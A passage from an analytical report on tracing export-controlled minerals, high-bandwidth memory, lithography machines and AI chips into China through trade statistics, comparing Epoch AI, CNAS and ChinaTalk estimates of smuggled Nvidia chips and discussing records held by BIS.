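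Foreign producers may have expanded that quickly, since mines outside China produced about 70,000 tonnes of antimony in 2025. Traders may have sold old stock, or Chinese oxide may have been declared as something else when it left the country. American buyers were probably also stockpiling, because apparent consumption rose 57 per cent in a year and real demand for batteries and flame retardants probably did not grow that fast. The 2025 figures are estimates, and a revision could shrink the gap.

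China's declared exports of antimony oxide stayed low, at 346 tonnes in March 2026 and 379 tonnes in April, according to *China's antimony oxide exports in December continued to rise MoM* from SMM, a Chinese metals-data company. They had averaged about 2,500 tonnes a month in 2024.

### A year's supply in a few crates

The gallium trade is so small that one person can affect the statistics. Levi Parker, who runs the American company Gallant Metals, told Reuters that he obtained about 200 kilograms a month from China. A shipping company relabelled the packages as iron, zinc or art supplies and sent them through another Asian country. Over a year that would be 2.4 tonnes, almost a tenth of estimated American gallium imports in 2025. A month's supply takes up about 34 litres, roughly the volume of a small suitcase.

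Gallium entering the United States was worth about $580 a kilogram in 2025 and zinc only a few dollars, so value per kilogram could reveal such a parcel if the smuggler declared its true value. But a smuggler who calls the contents zinc can also declare the price of zinc, and few customs officers would take an interest in a 200-kilogram parcel of cheap metal. Weighing the parcel wouldn't help either, because the declared weight is accurate.

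Recycling also makes the totals harder to interpret. Recorded Chinese exports of unwrought gallium fell 94 per cent in 2025, yet American imports of the metal more than doubled. Most of these imports came from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, which produce little or no new gallium but recover it from chipmaking waste. Hart and Funaiole think the metal probably came from this recycling, although they don't rule out transshipment. Much of the waste began as Chinese gallium, so the trade figures make American buyers look less dependent on China than they are.

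The rise in imports may also overstate how much gallium Americans used. Schnebele reports that consumption barely changed, at 19 tonnes, and that users' stocks stayed flat. The other 6 tonnes may have gone to traders or been exported. Companies also move gallium between their own sites. Neo Performance Materials has plants in Canada and the United States, and some of its gallium probably crosses the border more than once.

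Conclusions about germanium imports can depend heavily on which product codes an analyst counts. American imports of the metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, to 7 tonnes, but imports of germanium dioxide, mostly from Canada and Belgium in earlier years, rose from 11 to 17 tonnes of contained germanium. Imports of the two forms together fell by only a quarter, so the figure for metal alone would exaggerate any shortage. Tolcin attributes the extra dioxide to buyers trying to get ahead of possible tariffs on Canadian goods, so some of it may have replaced later orders.

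Makers of optical fibre can also use germanium tetrachloride, which the United States counts with other chlorides under one trade code. The US Geological Survey gives no import figure for it. The trade data are therefore weakest for a form of germanium with one of the clearest connections to data centres.

A material's price at the Chinese border can also be misleading. The average value per kilogram of unwrought gallium leaving China was 19 per cent lower after the controls than before, while the European market price peaked at 365 per cent above its earlier level. The Chinese figure includes sales under old contracts and leaves out the premium that later buyers paid, so it did not show the shortage.

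### High-bandwidth memory from South Korea

SK Hynix and Samsung make most high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in South Korea. TSMC packages the memory stacks with logic dies in Taiwan, so Korean exports to Taiwan are an early sign of how many accelerators TSMC can finish. The Korea Times' *Korea's memory chip exports to Taiwan up 225% in H1* (2024) reports that Korea's memory exports to Taiwan rose 225.7 per cent to $4.26 billion in the first half of 2024, while its memory exports to all countries rose 88.7 per cent. A general rise in memory prices would have raised both figures, so the difference suggests a rise in demand specific to Taiwan, and HBM is by far the most likely product.

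The Harmonized System has no code for HBM, so analysts use a Korean category called multi-chip packages, which covers products with several memory chips in one housing. Chiang and Strom, writing for DIGITIMES Asia, report that exports in this category from the districts where SK Hynix has its main factories were about $1.29 billion in January 2025. That was twice as much as a year earlier but 29.8 per cent less than in December, or 19.3 per cent less after adjusting for January's fewer working days.

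The multi-chip category includes packages for smartphones as well as HBM. This is a minor problem in the data for Taiwan, where chip packaging dominates demand, but a major one for China, where factories assemble hundreds of millions of phones a year. A rise in Korean multi-chip exports to China could reflect more HBM shipments or a new range of phones.

By 2026 rising memory prices had made the data harder to interpret. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May '26 Edition* (2026), a set of trade indicators from a semiconductor research company, reports that Korean HBM exports grew by 187 per cent in the year to April. Exports of ordinary DRAM, the memory in most computers, grew by 340 per cent, but the weight of memory exports from Korea, China and Taiwan hardly changed.

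TrendForce's *South Korea Chip Export Volume Falls Yet Revenue Surges* (2026) reports that Korea's chip exports weighed 3,242 tonnes in April, 11.9 per cent less than a year before, and links this to demand for light, expensive chips such as HBM. SemiAnalysis reports that the value of Korean chip exports grew by 158 per cent. If the two figures cover the same goods, value per kilogram nearly tripled (2.58 ÷ 0.881 = 2.93). HBM can't be the main reason, because ordinary DRAM exports grew faster. In 2024 a high value per kilogram was a useful sign of HBM, but by 2026 it could equally reflect a rise in the price of laptop memory.

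In August 2026 DIGITIMES reported, using SemiAnalysis data, that Korean HBM exports had shifted sharply from Taiwan towards Malaysia. SemiAnalysis had suggested in May that the cause was Intel's expansion of a Malaysian plant that packages processors with memory. This is a simpler explanation than smuggling, although many smuggling cases have involved Malaysia. If it is right, accelerators containing this HBM should later leave Malaysia, and Korean exports to Taiwan alone are no longer a good measure of world accelerator production.

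### Estimating China's memory stockpile

Since December 2024 the United States has restricted sales of HBM to China, including HBM made in Korea. Chinese companies that design accelerators, such as Huawei, therefore depend partly on what they bought beforehand. Nobody outside those companies can count the stacks in their warehouses, so analysts have to infer the stock by subtraction:

Stock = HBM received + HBM made in China − HBM used in accelerators − HBM lost in production

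Suppose Chinese companies received 6 million stacks, made none themselves, and built 700,000 accelerators with six stacks each. If they lost a tenth of the stacks in production, they used about 4.7 million and have 1.3 million left. If they had actually received 7.2 million, they would have 2.5 million left. Increasing the number received by a fifth nearly doubles the estimate of what remains, and Korean statistics don't directly measure how many stacks Chinese companies received.

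Another reason trade between Korea and China is a poor guide is that some of it is SK Hynix shipping goods to and from its own large memory factory in Wuxi, near Shanghai. China's memory imports from Korea rose 213 per cent in the year to April 2026, well after the HBM restrictions began. Higher prices for ordinary memory can explain most of that rise, and it is not evidence that HBM was getting through.

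China's memory exports to Hong Kong rose 338 per cent over the same year, while its memory exports to all destinations rose 236 per cent. Hong Kong's share of the total therefore grew by a factor of about 1.3 (4.38 ÷ 3.36 = 1.30). SemiAnalysis sees the rise in exports to Hong Kong as a possible attempt to avoid trade restrictions, but Hong Kong has long been a centre for trading chips, and a modest shift towards it needn't mean that anyone was evading controls.

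HBM also enters China inside other products. Chinese companies bought $18 billion of H20s before April 2025. At the price of about $12,300 used earlier, that would be about 1.5 million accelerators, containing nearly 9 million HBM stacks at six per accelerator. Korean statistics would have recorded that memory as exports to Taiwan, and Chinese customs would have recorded processors or servers. A list of Korean shipments to China would therefore leave out what may have been China's largest lawful supply of HBM.

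### Lithography machines and the rush before controls

Factories use lithography machines to project circuit patterns onto wafers. China records them under two eight-digit codes, 8486.20.31 for "step and repeat" machines and 8486.20.39 for other machines that project or draw patterns. According to *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*, the Netherlands was the largest supplier in 2023, followed by Japan. ASML builds its machines mainly in the Netherlands, and its two main rivals, Nikon and Canon, build theirs in Japan, so the country of origin nearly identifies the manufacturer.

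The Netherlands announced in March 2023 that it would restrict exports of more ASML machines. Chinese imports from the Netherlands then surged. The Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* attributes the rise to Chinese chipmakers buying machines while they still could. Each machine costs tens of millions of euros, enough for the purchases to affect the overall figures for Dutch exports to China. China's share of ASML's revenue fell from 36 per cent in 2024 to 29.1 per cent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. This is consistent with a rush that later eased, but the share could also have fallen because customers elsewhere bought more.

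Stockpiling is easiest to see in trade data when a government announces export controls before they take effect. China announced its graphite controls in October 2023, six weeks before they took effect, and exports of several graphite products rose in November. Its December 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony took effect immediately, so buyers had no notice period in which to stock up.

China's purchases of lithography machines stayed strong well into 2025. In one month that summer, its combined imports of lithography, etching and deposition machines rose 14 per cent from a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook Sample* (2026). Imports of deposition machines, which add thin layers of material to a wafer, fell 6 per cent, and imports of etching machines, which remove material, rose only 2 per cent, so lithography imports must have grown by much more than 14 per cent.

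Over the year to that point, imports of etching machines had risen 48 per cent. SemiAnalysis attributes this to the lithography stockpile, because a factory can't produce chips with lithography alone. If so, Chinese companies were starting to use the machines they had bought. They may also have needed more etching because ASML has never been allowed to sell its most advanced lithography machines to China, and without them a factory has to build up fine patterns through repeated rounds of printing and etching.

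From January to April 2026, China's lithography imports were 28 per cent lower than a year earlier and its etching imports 15 per cent lower. Its lithography imports in April were the lowest for any month since 2019. The fall was not part of a worldwide slump, because Korea's lithography imports rose 286 per cent that month to about $780 million and Taiwan's rose 176 per cent to about $1 billion.

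Earlier stockpiling would explain that pattern, but so could tighter controls, competition from Chinese toolmakers or ASML's need to serve Korean and Taiwanese customers. A single month's figure is also weak evidence in this trade. Korea's imports in April 2025 were only about $200 million, roughly the price of one of ASML's most advanced machines. A delivery that slips from the last day of one month to the first day of the next can change a month's year-on-year growth rate by 100 percentage points.

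Provincial data can help show which companies are buying. Chinese customs publishes trade by the province where the importer is located, and most large chip factories are in a few known cities. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) finds that chipmaking equipment imports are increasingly concentrated in Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has factories in all three. A sudden delivery of Dutch machines to a province with only one large chip factory would be much stronger evidence of who the buyer is.

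SemiAnalysis tracks two Chinese memory companies, CXMT and YMTC, using export data from the places where they have factories. In April 2026 exports from CXMT's locations rose 776 per cent in value but only 39 per cent in units, so most of the increase came from higher prices. The method works less well for imports if a head office or a purchasing agent in another province files the declaration.

### What a machine's price reveals

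A modern lithography machine of the immersion type costs about $75 million, while a new machine for less demanding layers can cost $15 million. If a customs record gives the number of machines and their total value, an analyst can estimate the mix:

s = (u − p₁) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)

Here s is the share of immersion machines, u is the average import value, and p₁ and p₂ are the prices of the cheaper and more expensive types. Ten machines worth $450 million have an average value of $45 million, so s = (45 − 15) ÷ (75 − 15), or half, which would mean five machines of each type.

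But ten second-hand immersion machines at $45 million each would give the same average. A used ASML machine that a Korean factory sells to China still counts as Dutch. A falling average price could therefore mean that Chinese buyers had switched to older technology or were paying less for the same machines.

In October 2025 DIGITIMES's *China's high-end lithography imports shrink, unit prices soar* described a shift towards fewer and more advanced machines. The shift matters for policy because importing fewer machines does not necessarily reduce what China can make with them. The rise in unit prices could also come partly from ASML charging more for the same models, so an analyst would need to compare China's unit prices with what Korean and Taiwanese buyers paid for those models.

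For other chipmaking machines, the country of origin is a much less reliable indicator of which company made the machine. Chinese imports of chip tools from the United States fell by more than a third in 2025, to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. Imports from Singapore rose to $5.7 billion, and imports from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. Someone looking only at the American figure could wrongly conclude that export controls had largely ended the trade.

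American companies were still selling a great deal to China. TrendForce reports that the three largest US toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion in revenue from China in their 2025 financial years. Companies such as Applied Materials and KLA have factories in Singapore, but even if the three largest toolmakers had made every tool in the customs figures for the United States, Singapore and Malaysia, the total would be only $11.1 billion. Machines from factories in other countries, along with spare parts and servicing, probably make up much of the other $8 billion. None of this trade is necessarily illegal. There is a similar gap between Nvidia's Singapore revenue and its deliveries there.

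### Why some flows are easier to read than others

| Goods | How specific is the code? | What quantity or price can show | Where the goods disappear from view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antimony oxide | One six-digit code worldwide | Tonnes of antimony | Processing in a third country |
| Gallium metal | Separate only in national codes | Kilograms of gallium | Wafers, scrap and mislabelled parcels |
| HBM | None; analysts use multi-chip packages | Little when memory prices are rising | Inside finished accelerators |
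| Lithography machines | Two Chinese codes | Likely type of machine | Second-hand sales are hard to separate |
| AI servers | Shared with ordinary computers | Little without the model | Reselling and false descriptions |

A specific customs code makes a good easier to track, but it isn't enough on its own. Gallium has its own American code and is still difficult to follow, because a commercially useful amount fits in a suitcase. The size of a shipment relative to the whole market also matters. A thousand tonnes of antimony is noticeable in almost any country's statistics, whereas $250 million of servers could go unnoticed in a month of Malaysian trade.

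ASML tends to know where its lithography machines are, which customs codes don't show, because its engineers install the machines and usually return to maintain them. Servers with Nvidia chips are harder to track because they work without Nvidia's help and their owners can resell them soon after buying them.

Customs data are also easier to use when traders have no reason to hide a shipment. In April 2026, when conflict around the Strait of Hormuz disrupted supplies of helium, which chip factories use for cooling, China's helium imports fell 45 per cent in a month. Imports from Qatar fell 56 per cent, while those from the United States were 510 per cent higher than a year earlier. SemiAnalysis could read this directly from customs data because the traders had no ban to evade. With antimony, the Chinese exporter had a reason to hide the American buyer, but the buyer had no legal reason to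 hide the antimony. Sellers of diverted servers likewise have a reason to hide their Chinese customers, who have no legal reason to hide the servers, but Chinese officials publish much less about individual shipments than American officials do.

The flows that are easier to track are more useful for measuring production than for finding the final buyer. Data on Korean HBM exports can help an analyst estimate how many accelerators TSMC and its competitors can package, but can't show whether the finished accelerators went to Texas, Johor or Shenzhen.

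## Estimates of how many chips were smuggled

No customs service counts smuggled chips, so researchers have to extrapolate a total from indictments, press reports and sellers' advertisements. The most detailed attempt is a model that Epoch AI published in April 2026. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The model leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

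### One total, estimated twice

Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI therefore estimates the number of smuggled chips at both points and checks whether the two estimates roughly agree.

The diversion estimate starts from twelve reported cases in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for nine-tenths of that computing power. The smallest case involves a student with six A100s. The list excludes attempts known to have failed.

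The model then discounts the allegations. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of Super Micro's servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 unexplained chips. A further discount covers mistakes in the reporting, which the model takes to be about 80 per cent accurate. Dividing by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light, gives the total:

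Diverted chips = (reported chips × share that reached China × accuracy of reports) ÷ detection rate

The resale estimate ignores these routes and looks at the market inside China:

Resold chips = sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of smuggled chips that go through such sellers

Epoch AI took its starting figures for this part from Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The number of sellers is based mainly on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, which found more than 70 sellers advertising in July 2024 and contacted 25 of them. For 2025, Epoch AI widens the range to between 20 and 200 sellers because fewer reporters were counting them. It also allows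 for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the H20 was banned and the Financial Times reported that one seller, Gate of the Era, had moved almost $400 million worth of chips.

Some Chinese companies arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI guesses that only about 82 per cent of smuggled chips go through these sellers. With middle values for 2024, the estimate is 75 sellers × 1,600 chips each ÷ 0.82, or about 146,000 chips.

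The real model uses Monte Carlo simulation instead of middle values. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from its assumed range, calculates a total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90 per cent interval is the range that holds the central 90 per cent of results. This method carries uncertainty through the calculation well, but the interval is only as reliable as the assumed input ranges.

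The diversion side gives a median of about 530,000 H100e (180,000 to 1.6 million), and the resale side about 700,000 (230,000 to 2.3 million).

### What the detection rate does to the answer

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is 25 per cent, based partly on analogies with the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 per cent) and corporate fraud (about 33 per cent). Epoch argues that the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The report's main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, but a note gives 10 to 60 per cent.

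The table shows the reported total divided by three detection rates. The last column starts from a discounted total of about 153,000 H100e instead of 282,000. This rough discount uses the midpoints of the ranges for Super Micro and Megaspeed, then subtracts 20 per cent for errors in the reporting.

| Detection rate | Reported total ÷ rate | Discounted total ÷ rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2.8 million H100e | 1.5 million H100e |
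| 25 per cent | 1.1 million H100e | 610,000 H100e |
| 80 per cent | 350,000 H100e | 190,000 H100e |

The simple division gives about twice Epoch AI's diversion estimate because it treats every allegation as true. The discounted figures come close to the published median and interval but don't match exactly, because the full model draws each discount at random instead of fixing it at the midpoint. The resemblance suggests that the width of the diversion estimate's interval comes mostly from the detection rate. Lowering that rate from 80 to 10 per cent multiplies the total by eight, while counting all of Megaspeed's missing chips instead of none multiplies it by less than two and a half.

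A single detection rate for all cases is also a strong assumption. Someone who diverts $2.5 billion of servers leaves far more evidence than someone who carries A100s in a suitcase. Suppose investigators and reporters find half of the trade in schemes as large as Super Micro's and Megaspeed's but only a tenth of the rest. The discounted total is then about 500,000 H100e, nearly half of it in small schemes. The total is much larger if one more scheme of Super Micro's size is still undiscovered. With so few large cases, an estimate that a quarter of smuggling has come to light is consistent with several more large schemes, or with no more large schemes and a great many small ones.

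### Why the blend is higher than expected

Epoch AI averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because it rests on specific cases. The published median is 660,000, which is above 615,000, the midpoint of 530,000 and 700,000, although the extra weight on diversion, the lower estimate, might be expected to put it below.

This happens because both distributions have a long tail of high values. For example, suppose two uncertain quantities can each be 1, 2 or 6 with equal probability. Each has a median of 2, but if you draw one value from each and average them, the median average is 3.5, because a single 6 raises the average to at least 3.5. If both of Epoch AI's estimates are roughly lognormal (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale) and the draws are independent, a weight of 60 per cent on diversion gives a median of about 660,000 and an interval of roughly 290,000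 to 1.5 million, very close to the published figures.

Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval, because a very high draw from one is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other. That is reasonable if their errors are unrelated, which isn't clear. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the list of resale evidence, and Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may have come from the scheme in the Super Micro indictment. An alternative would be to treat the estimates as competing alternatives and draw from one or the other at random. By the same rough calculation, that gives an interval of about 200,000 to 1.9 million, which probably reflects the uncertainty better.

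It also weakens Epoch AI's conclusion that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000 H100e. The diversion estimate alone gives a roughly one-in-five chance that the total is lower.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Grunewald and Fist estimated smuggling in 2024 only. Their median is about 140,000 chips, with a range from around 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023 they had thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their central figure rose about elevenfold after the press began to find large deals.

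They modelled two pathways. In the first, many shell companies buy small batches from resellers, and the total is the number of sellers in China multiplied by sales per seller. In the second, between one and ten cloud companies act as fronts, each buying between 10,000 and 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 per cent of them. They gave a 75 per cent chance that only the first pathway mattered in 2024, a 20 per cent chance that both did, and a 5 per cent chance that the whole framework was wrong.

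The estimate for the first pathway depends heavily on a few large sellers. According to Grunewald and Fist, press reports suggest that a typical seller moved only about 200 chips a year. Seventy such sellers would account for 14,000 chips, a tenth of the median estimate. The rest comes from allowing for sellers who handle thousands. Reports of single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips give this some support, but reporters are more likely to write about large deals, and nobody knows how many sellers operate on that scale.

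As a separate check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with controlled chips and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applying these averages to all the listings gives 98,400 chips, which the paper rounds to 100,000. Some listings were probably fake, and several sellers may have advertised the same stock. But the estimate covers only stock on sale in one month, not chips sold earlier, and the largest buyers are unlikely to buy through web forums.

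*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria, gives a median estimate of 312,000 H100e smuggled in 2025, using a simulation similar to the one CNAS ran for 2024. Adding the CNAS median for 2024 gives a two-year total of 452,000 H100e, with an interval of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI dates this work to April 2025, but the article discusses the Super Micro charges of March 2026. Before that indictment, the simulation had given a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025, so including it raised the estimate by 30 per cent.

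The table shows the medians as Epoch AI tabulates them, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| | CNAS, by Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
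| H100e, both years | | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ less in the number of chips than in computing power. Over the two years, Epoch AI's chip count is 23 per cent higher than the CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates combined, but its figure in H100 equivalents is 47 per cent higher. About half of the difference in computing power therefore comes from assumptions about which models smugglers chose. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that about 83 per cent of the chips were H100s or H200s, and the CNAS model assumes about 67 per cent, with most of the rest being the much slower A100. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were B200s or B300s, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. The Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after chip on the black market, which favours Epoch AI's mix.

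ChinaTalk also counts each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100e. If a third of them were A100s, as the CNAS model assumes, they would equal just over 100,000 H100e, and ChinaTalk's two-year total would fall to about 415,000.

The three models also give very different estimates of smuggled chips' share of China's computing power, which are not directly comparable because the models measure that power differently. Epoch AI puts the share at about a third. ChinaTalk puts it at about a sixth, but its total of 2.8 million H100e includes a million that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips made up 10 per cent of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024, measured by how well each chip performs in practice.

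The medians agree to within 50 per cent, but this only weakly confirms any of them because the estimates share methods and sources. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS result for its first year and a version of the CNAS method for its second. The resale half of Epoch AI's model uses the CNAS ranges for sellers and sales. All three estimates rely on the same handful of newspaper investigations, and the two later ones also rely on the Super Micro indictment. If half of the 70 sellers in the Wall Street Journal's count had been reselling one another's stock, all three estimates would be too high. The researchers also know each other's work well, and Epoch AI thanks Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria for their comments. The diversion half of Epoch AI's model is the most independent part, but it is also the part that depends on the detection rate.

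In a companion article, ChinaTalk checked its supply estimate by estimating how much computing power China's AI companies would need for the work they do, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. But smuggled chips are such a small part of that total that the match is only weak evidence of how many were smuggled. Doubling ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate would raise its supply figure to about 3.3 million H100e, well inside its interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

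### Setting the models beside the trade gap

None of these models uses national trade statistics as an input, so the gap Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade is more independent evidence. It isn't completely independent, because the count of Megaspeed's missing chips starts from Malaysian and Indonesian import records, and those chips make up two-fifths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of cases.

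The gap and Epoch AI's estimates both cover 2024 and 2025. All conversions in the table use the prices and mix of chips in the Super Micro case, which give about 56,000 H100e per billion dollars.

| Quantity, 2024–25 | H100e | Value of servers |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia–China gap, if all of it was smuggled servers | 180,000 | $3.2bn |
| Cases on Epoch AI's list | 282,000 | $5.0bn |
| Epoch AI, low end | 290,000 | $5.1bn |
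| Epoch AI, median | 660,000 | $11.7bn |
| Epoch AI, high end | 1.6 million | $28bn |

The gap is compatible with the model. Even if the whole gap were smuggling, it would account for only 27 per cent of the model's median, or 8 to 32 per cent using the lower and higher conversions worked out earlier.

Adding the gap to the list of cases could count some servers twice. The most likely overlap is Megaspeed, which kept most of its hardware in Malaysia. If all its missing chips went to China with Malaysia declared as their origin, they would account for about $1.7 billion of the $3.2 billion gap, and the combined total would be about 350,000 H100e. The total would be 460,000 if there were no overlap, and 282,000 if the gap consisted entirely of cases already on the list.

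The Super Micro servers are probably not part of the gap, because they seem to have gone through Thailand. Grunewald reports that OBON, a firm in Bangkok, received about $2.5 billion worth of them.

If the median is right, then, and the whole Malaysian gap is smuggling, other routes must have carried about $8.5 billion of servers. Thailand could account for up to $2.5 billion of that. The remaining $6 billion would have to come from several kinds of trade that the Malaysian comparison can't detect:

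- servers built in Taiwan or the United States whose Chinese importers declared their origin correctly;
- goods that merchants in Japan, Indonesia and elsewhere sent to Hong Kong and then took across the border to Shenzhen, as the Financial Times has described;
- loose cards and modules, which Chinese server makers appear to have built into their own machines;
- shipments that neither side declared as computers. Sellers told reporters of labelling them as tea or toys.

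Six billion dollars over two years is $250 million a month. That could easily go unnoticed, given that China and Hong Kong imported between $4.4 billion and $11.2 billion of AI-related goods in individual months of 2024. Even the full $11.7 billion would average less than $500 million a month, so the median is also consistent with Chinese import totals. The high end of the interval is harder to reconcile with those totals because it would require nearly $1.2 billion a month. That is more than a quarter of the imports recorded in January 2024, though most of the smuggling would have come later, when imports were larger.

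One could also try to work backwards from the gap to a total:

Total smuggled = smuggled servers in the gap ÷ (m × r)

Here m is the share of all smuggling that went through Malaysia, and r is the share of the servers smuggled through Malaysia that appear in the gap. Nobody has measured either. If half of all smuggling went through Malaysia, the total would be 360,000 H100e if all of those servers appeared in the gap and 720,000 if half did. If a quarter went through Malaysia and half of those servers appeared, the total would be 1.4 million. All three totals are inside Epoch AI's interval.

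The Malaysian gap therefore makes it somewhat less likely that smuggling was negligible, but does little to narrow the range of estimates. Repeating the comparison for Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Hong Kong would be more useful. Large unexplained gaps on several routes would make the higher estimates easier to believe. Finding none would be less informative, since smuggling doesn't always leave a gap.

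### New evidence since April 2026

Epoch AI's list of cases was out of date within months. The Information reported the largest new case, and Grunewald summarised its reporting in November 2026. Two people who know Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed, said she had helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China.

That is more than Epoch AI's twelve cases combined, though an unknown part of it overlaps with them. It adds about 110,000 new chips if it includes all those in the Megaspeed and Super Micro cases, and 240,000 if it includes none of them. The reported total would be between 267,000 and 397,000 chips, or 57 to 85 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000. Either most of the smuggling has been publicly reported, and the detection rate is far above 25 per cent, or the median is too low.

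The claim is weaker evidence than an indictment because it rests on two unnamed people. Some of the shipments may also have taken place in 2026, outside the period that Epoch AI covers. The average price is $31,250 per chip, the same as in Epoch AI's figures for Super Micro. That may be a coincidence, or somebody may have calculated the number of chips from the dollar value instead of counting them.

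Other developments raise some of the inputs. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case now allege that about $2.5 billion of servers went to China, which is the top of the range in Epoch AI's model. Using that figure in the rough calculation above, with a 25 per cent detection rate, raises the result from 610,000 to about 725,000 H100e. Grunewald also reports that two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. If they are right, Nvidia's count of installed chips may be too high, which would make the estimate of missing chips too low.

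Nvidia's Jensen Huang had long maintained that there was no evidence of chips being diverted to China, but Deccan Chronicle's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that he now accepted it had happened. The next day he told the Senate Banking Committee that the supply chain was vast and that "along the path, there are sources of leakages", according to The News International's *Nvidia chips may be smuggled, says Jensen Huang* (2026). The Hitavada's *Jensen Huang concedes Nvidia chips have been smuggled* (2026) reports that he insisted Nvidia had complied with American export law and had not knowingly diverted anything.

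Nvidia still disputes that the amounts matter. In October 2026 a security firm found 32 B300 chips on the network of state-owned China Telecom, but could not tell where the chips physically were. Nvidia responded that smuggling is "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

Even on Epoch AI's figures, smuggled chips were a small part of Nvidia's business. The median estimate for 2025, 480,000 H100 equivalents, corresponds to about $8.5 billion of servers. That is 4 per cent of Nvidia's revenue for the year to January 2026, and part of the money went to other suppliers. All the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 made up about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but about a third of China's.

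## Records that only governments hold, and new reporting duties

American officials could test some of these estimates against records that outsiders never see. A US exporter's electronic filing lists the seller, the foreign buyer and any intermediary, along with the shipment's value, weight, destination and customs code. For controlled goods, it also includes the ECCN. Officials can therefore total the exports filed under ECCN 4A090 for each buyer, while outside analysts have to guess how much of the trade under customs code 8471.50 consists of AI servers.

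The filing also has a field for the type of buyer, with "reseller" as one option. In the Super Micro case, a search by buyer should have shown a little-known South-East Asian company taking a large share of the $2.5 billion of servers, because many of them were first shipped from the United States. It is not public whether anyone at BIS ran such a search.

BIS also holds licence applications, which list quantities and intended users. According to Avellar and Grunewald, chip factories send BIS quarterly reports on some of the designers they make chips for, and data centres with pre-approved status report twice a year.

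BIS depends on other governments for records of what happens abroad. American customs has agreements with many foreign customs services to assist in each other's investigations, but an investigator normally has to know which company or shipment to ask about.

### Where the official view ends

An export filing records one shipment. If a buyer in Kuala Lumpur then resells a server to a neighbour, nobody files anything in the United States. Avellar and Grunewald point out that filings and licence applications count everything a customer has ever received, so they can't show what the customer still has.

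The filings also leave out servers flown directly from Taiwan to Malaysia. Until November 2026 most of those shipments needed no American licence, so BIS may have had no record of its own for one of the busiest routes. It could ask Nvidia for sales records, as the Commerce Department did with Megaspeed in May 2025, but only after it became suspicious.

American law still applies after a resale, but enforcing it is harder. BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, while an arrest requires an indictment and usually an extradition. Tracing the chips from owner to owner would require reading foreign companies' books and perhaps visiting their premises, which Avellar and Grunewald consider impractical without formal agreements between governments. They conclude that document checks are mainly useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling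 directly to prohibited customers.

BIS also has limited money and old computer systems. The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in the 2027 financial year, less than a fifth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not be enough. BIS has the authority to compare licences, invoices and shipping documents, but they found it unclear how systematically the agency does so. They suggest an online platform where companies would upload the documents and a language model would read them.

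Such software could find an invoice for more chips than the licence allows. It would be less useful against the false leases alleged in the Super Micro case, because a careful smuggler makes sure the documents agree with one another.

### The November 2026 rule

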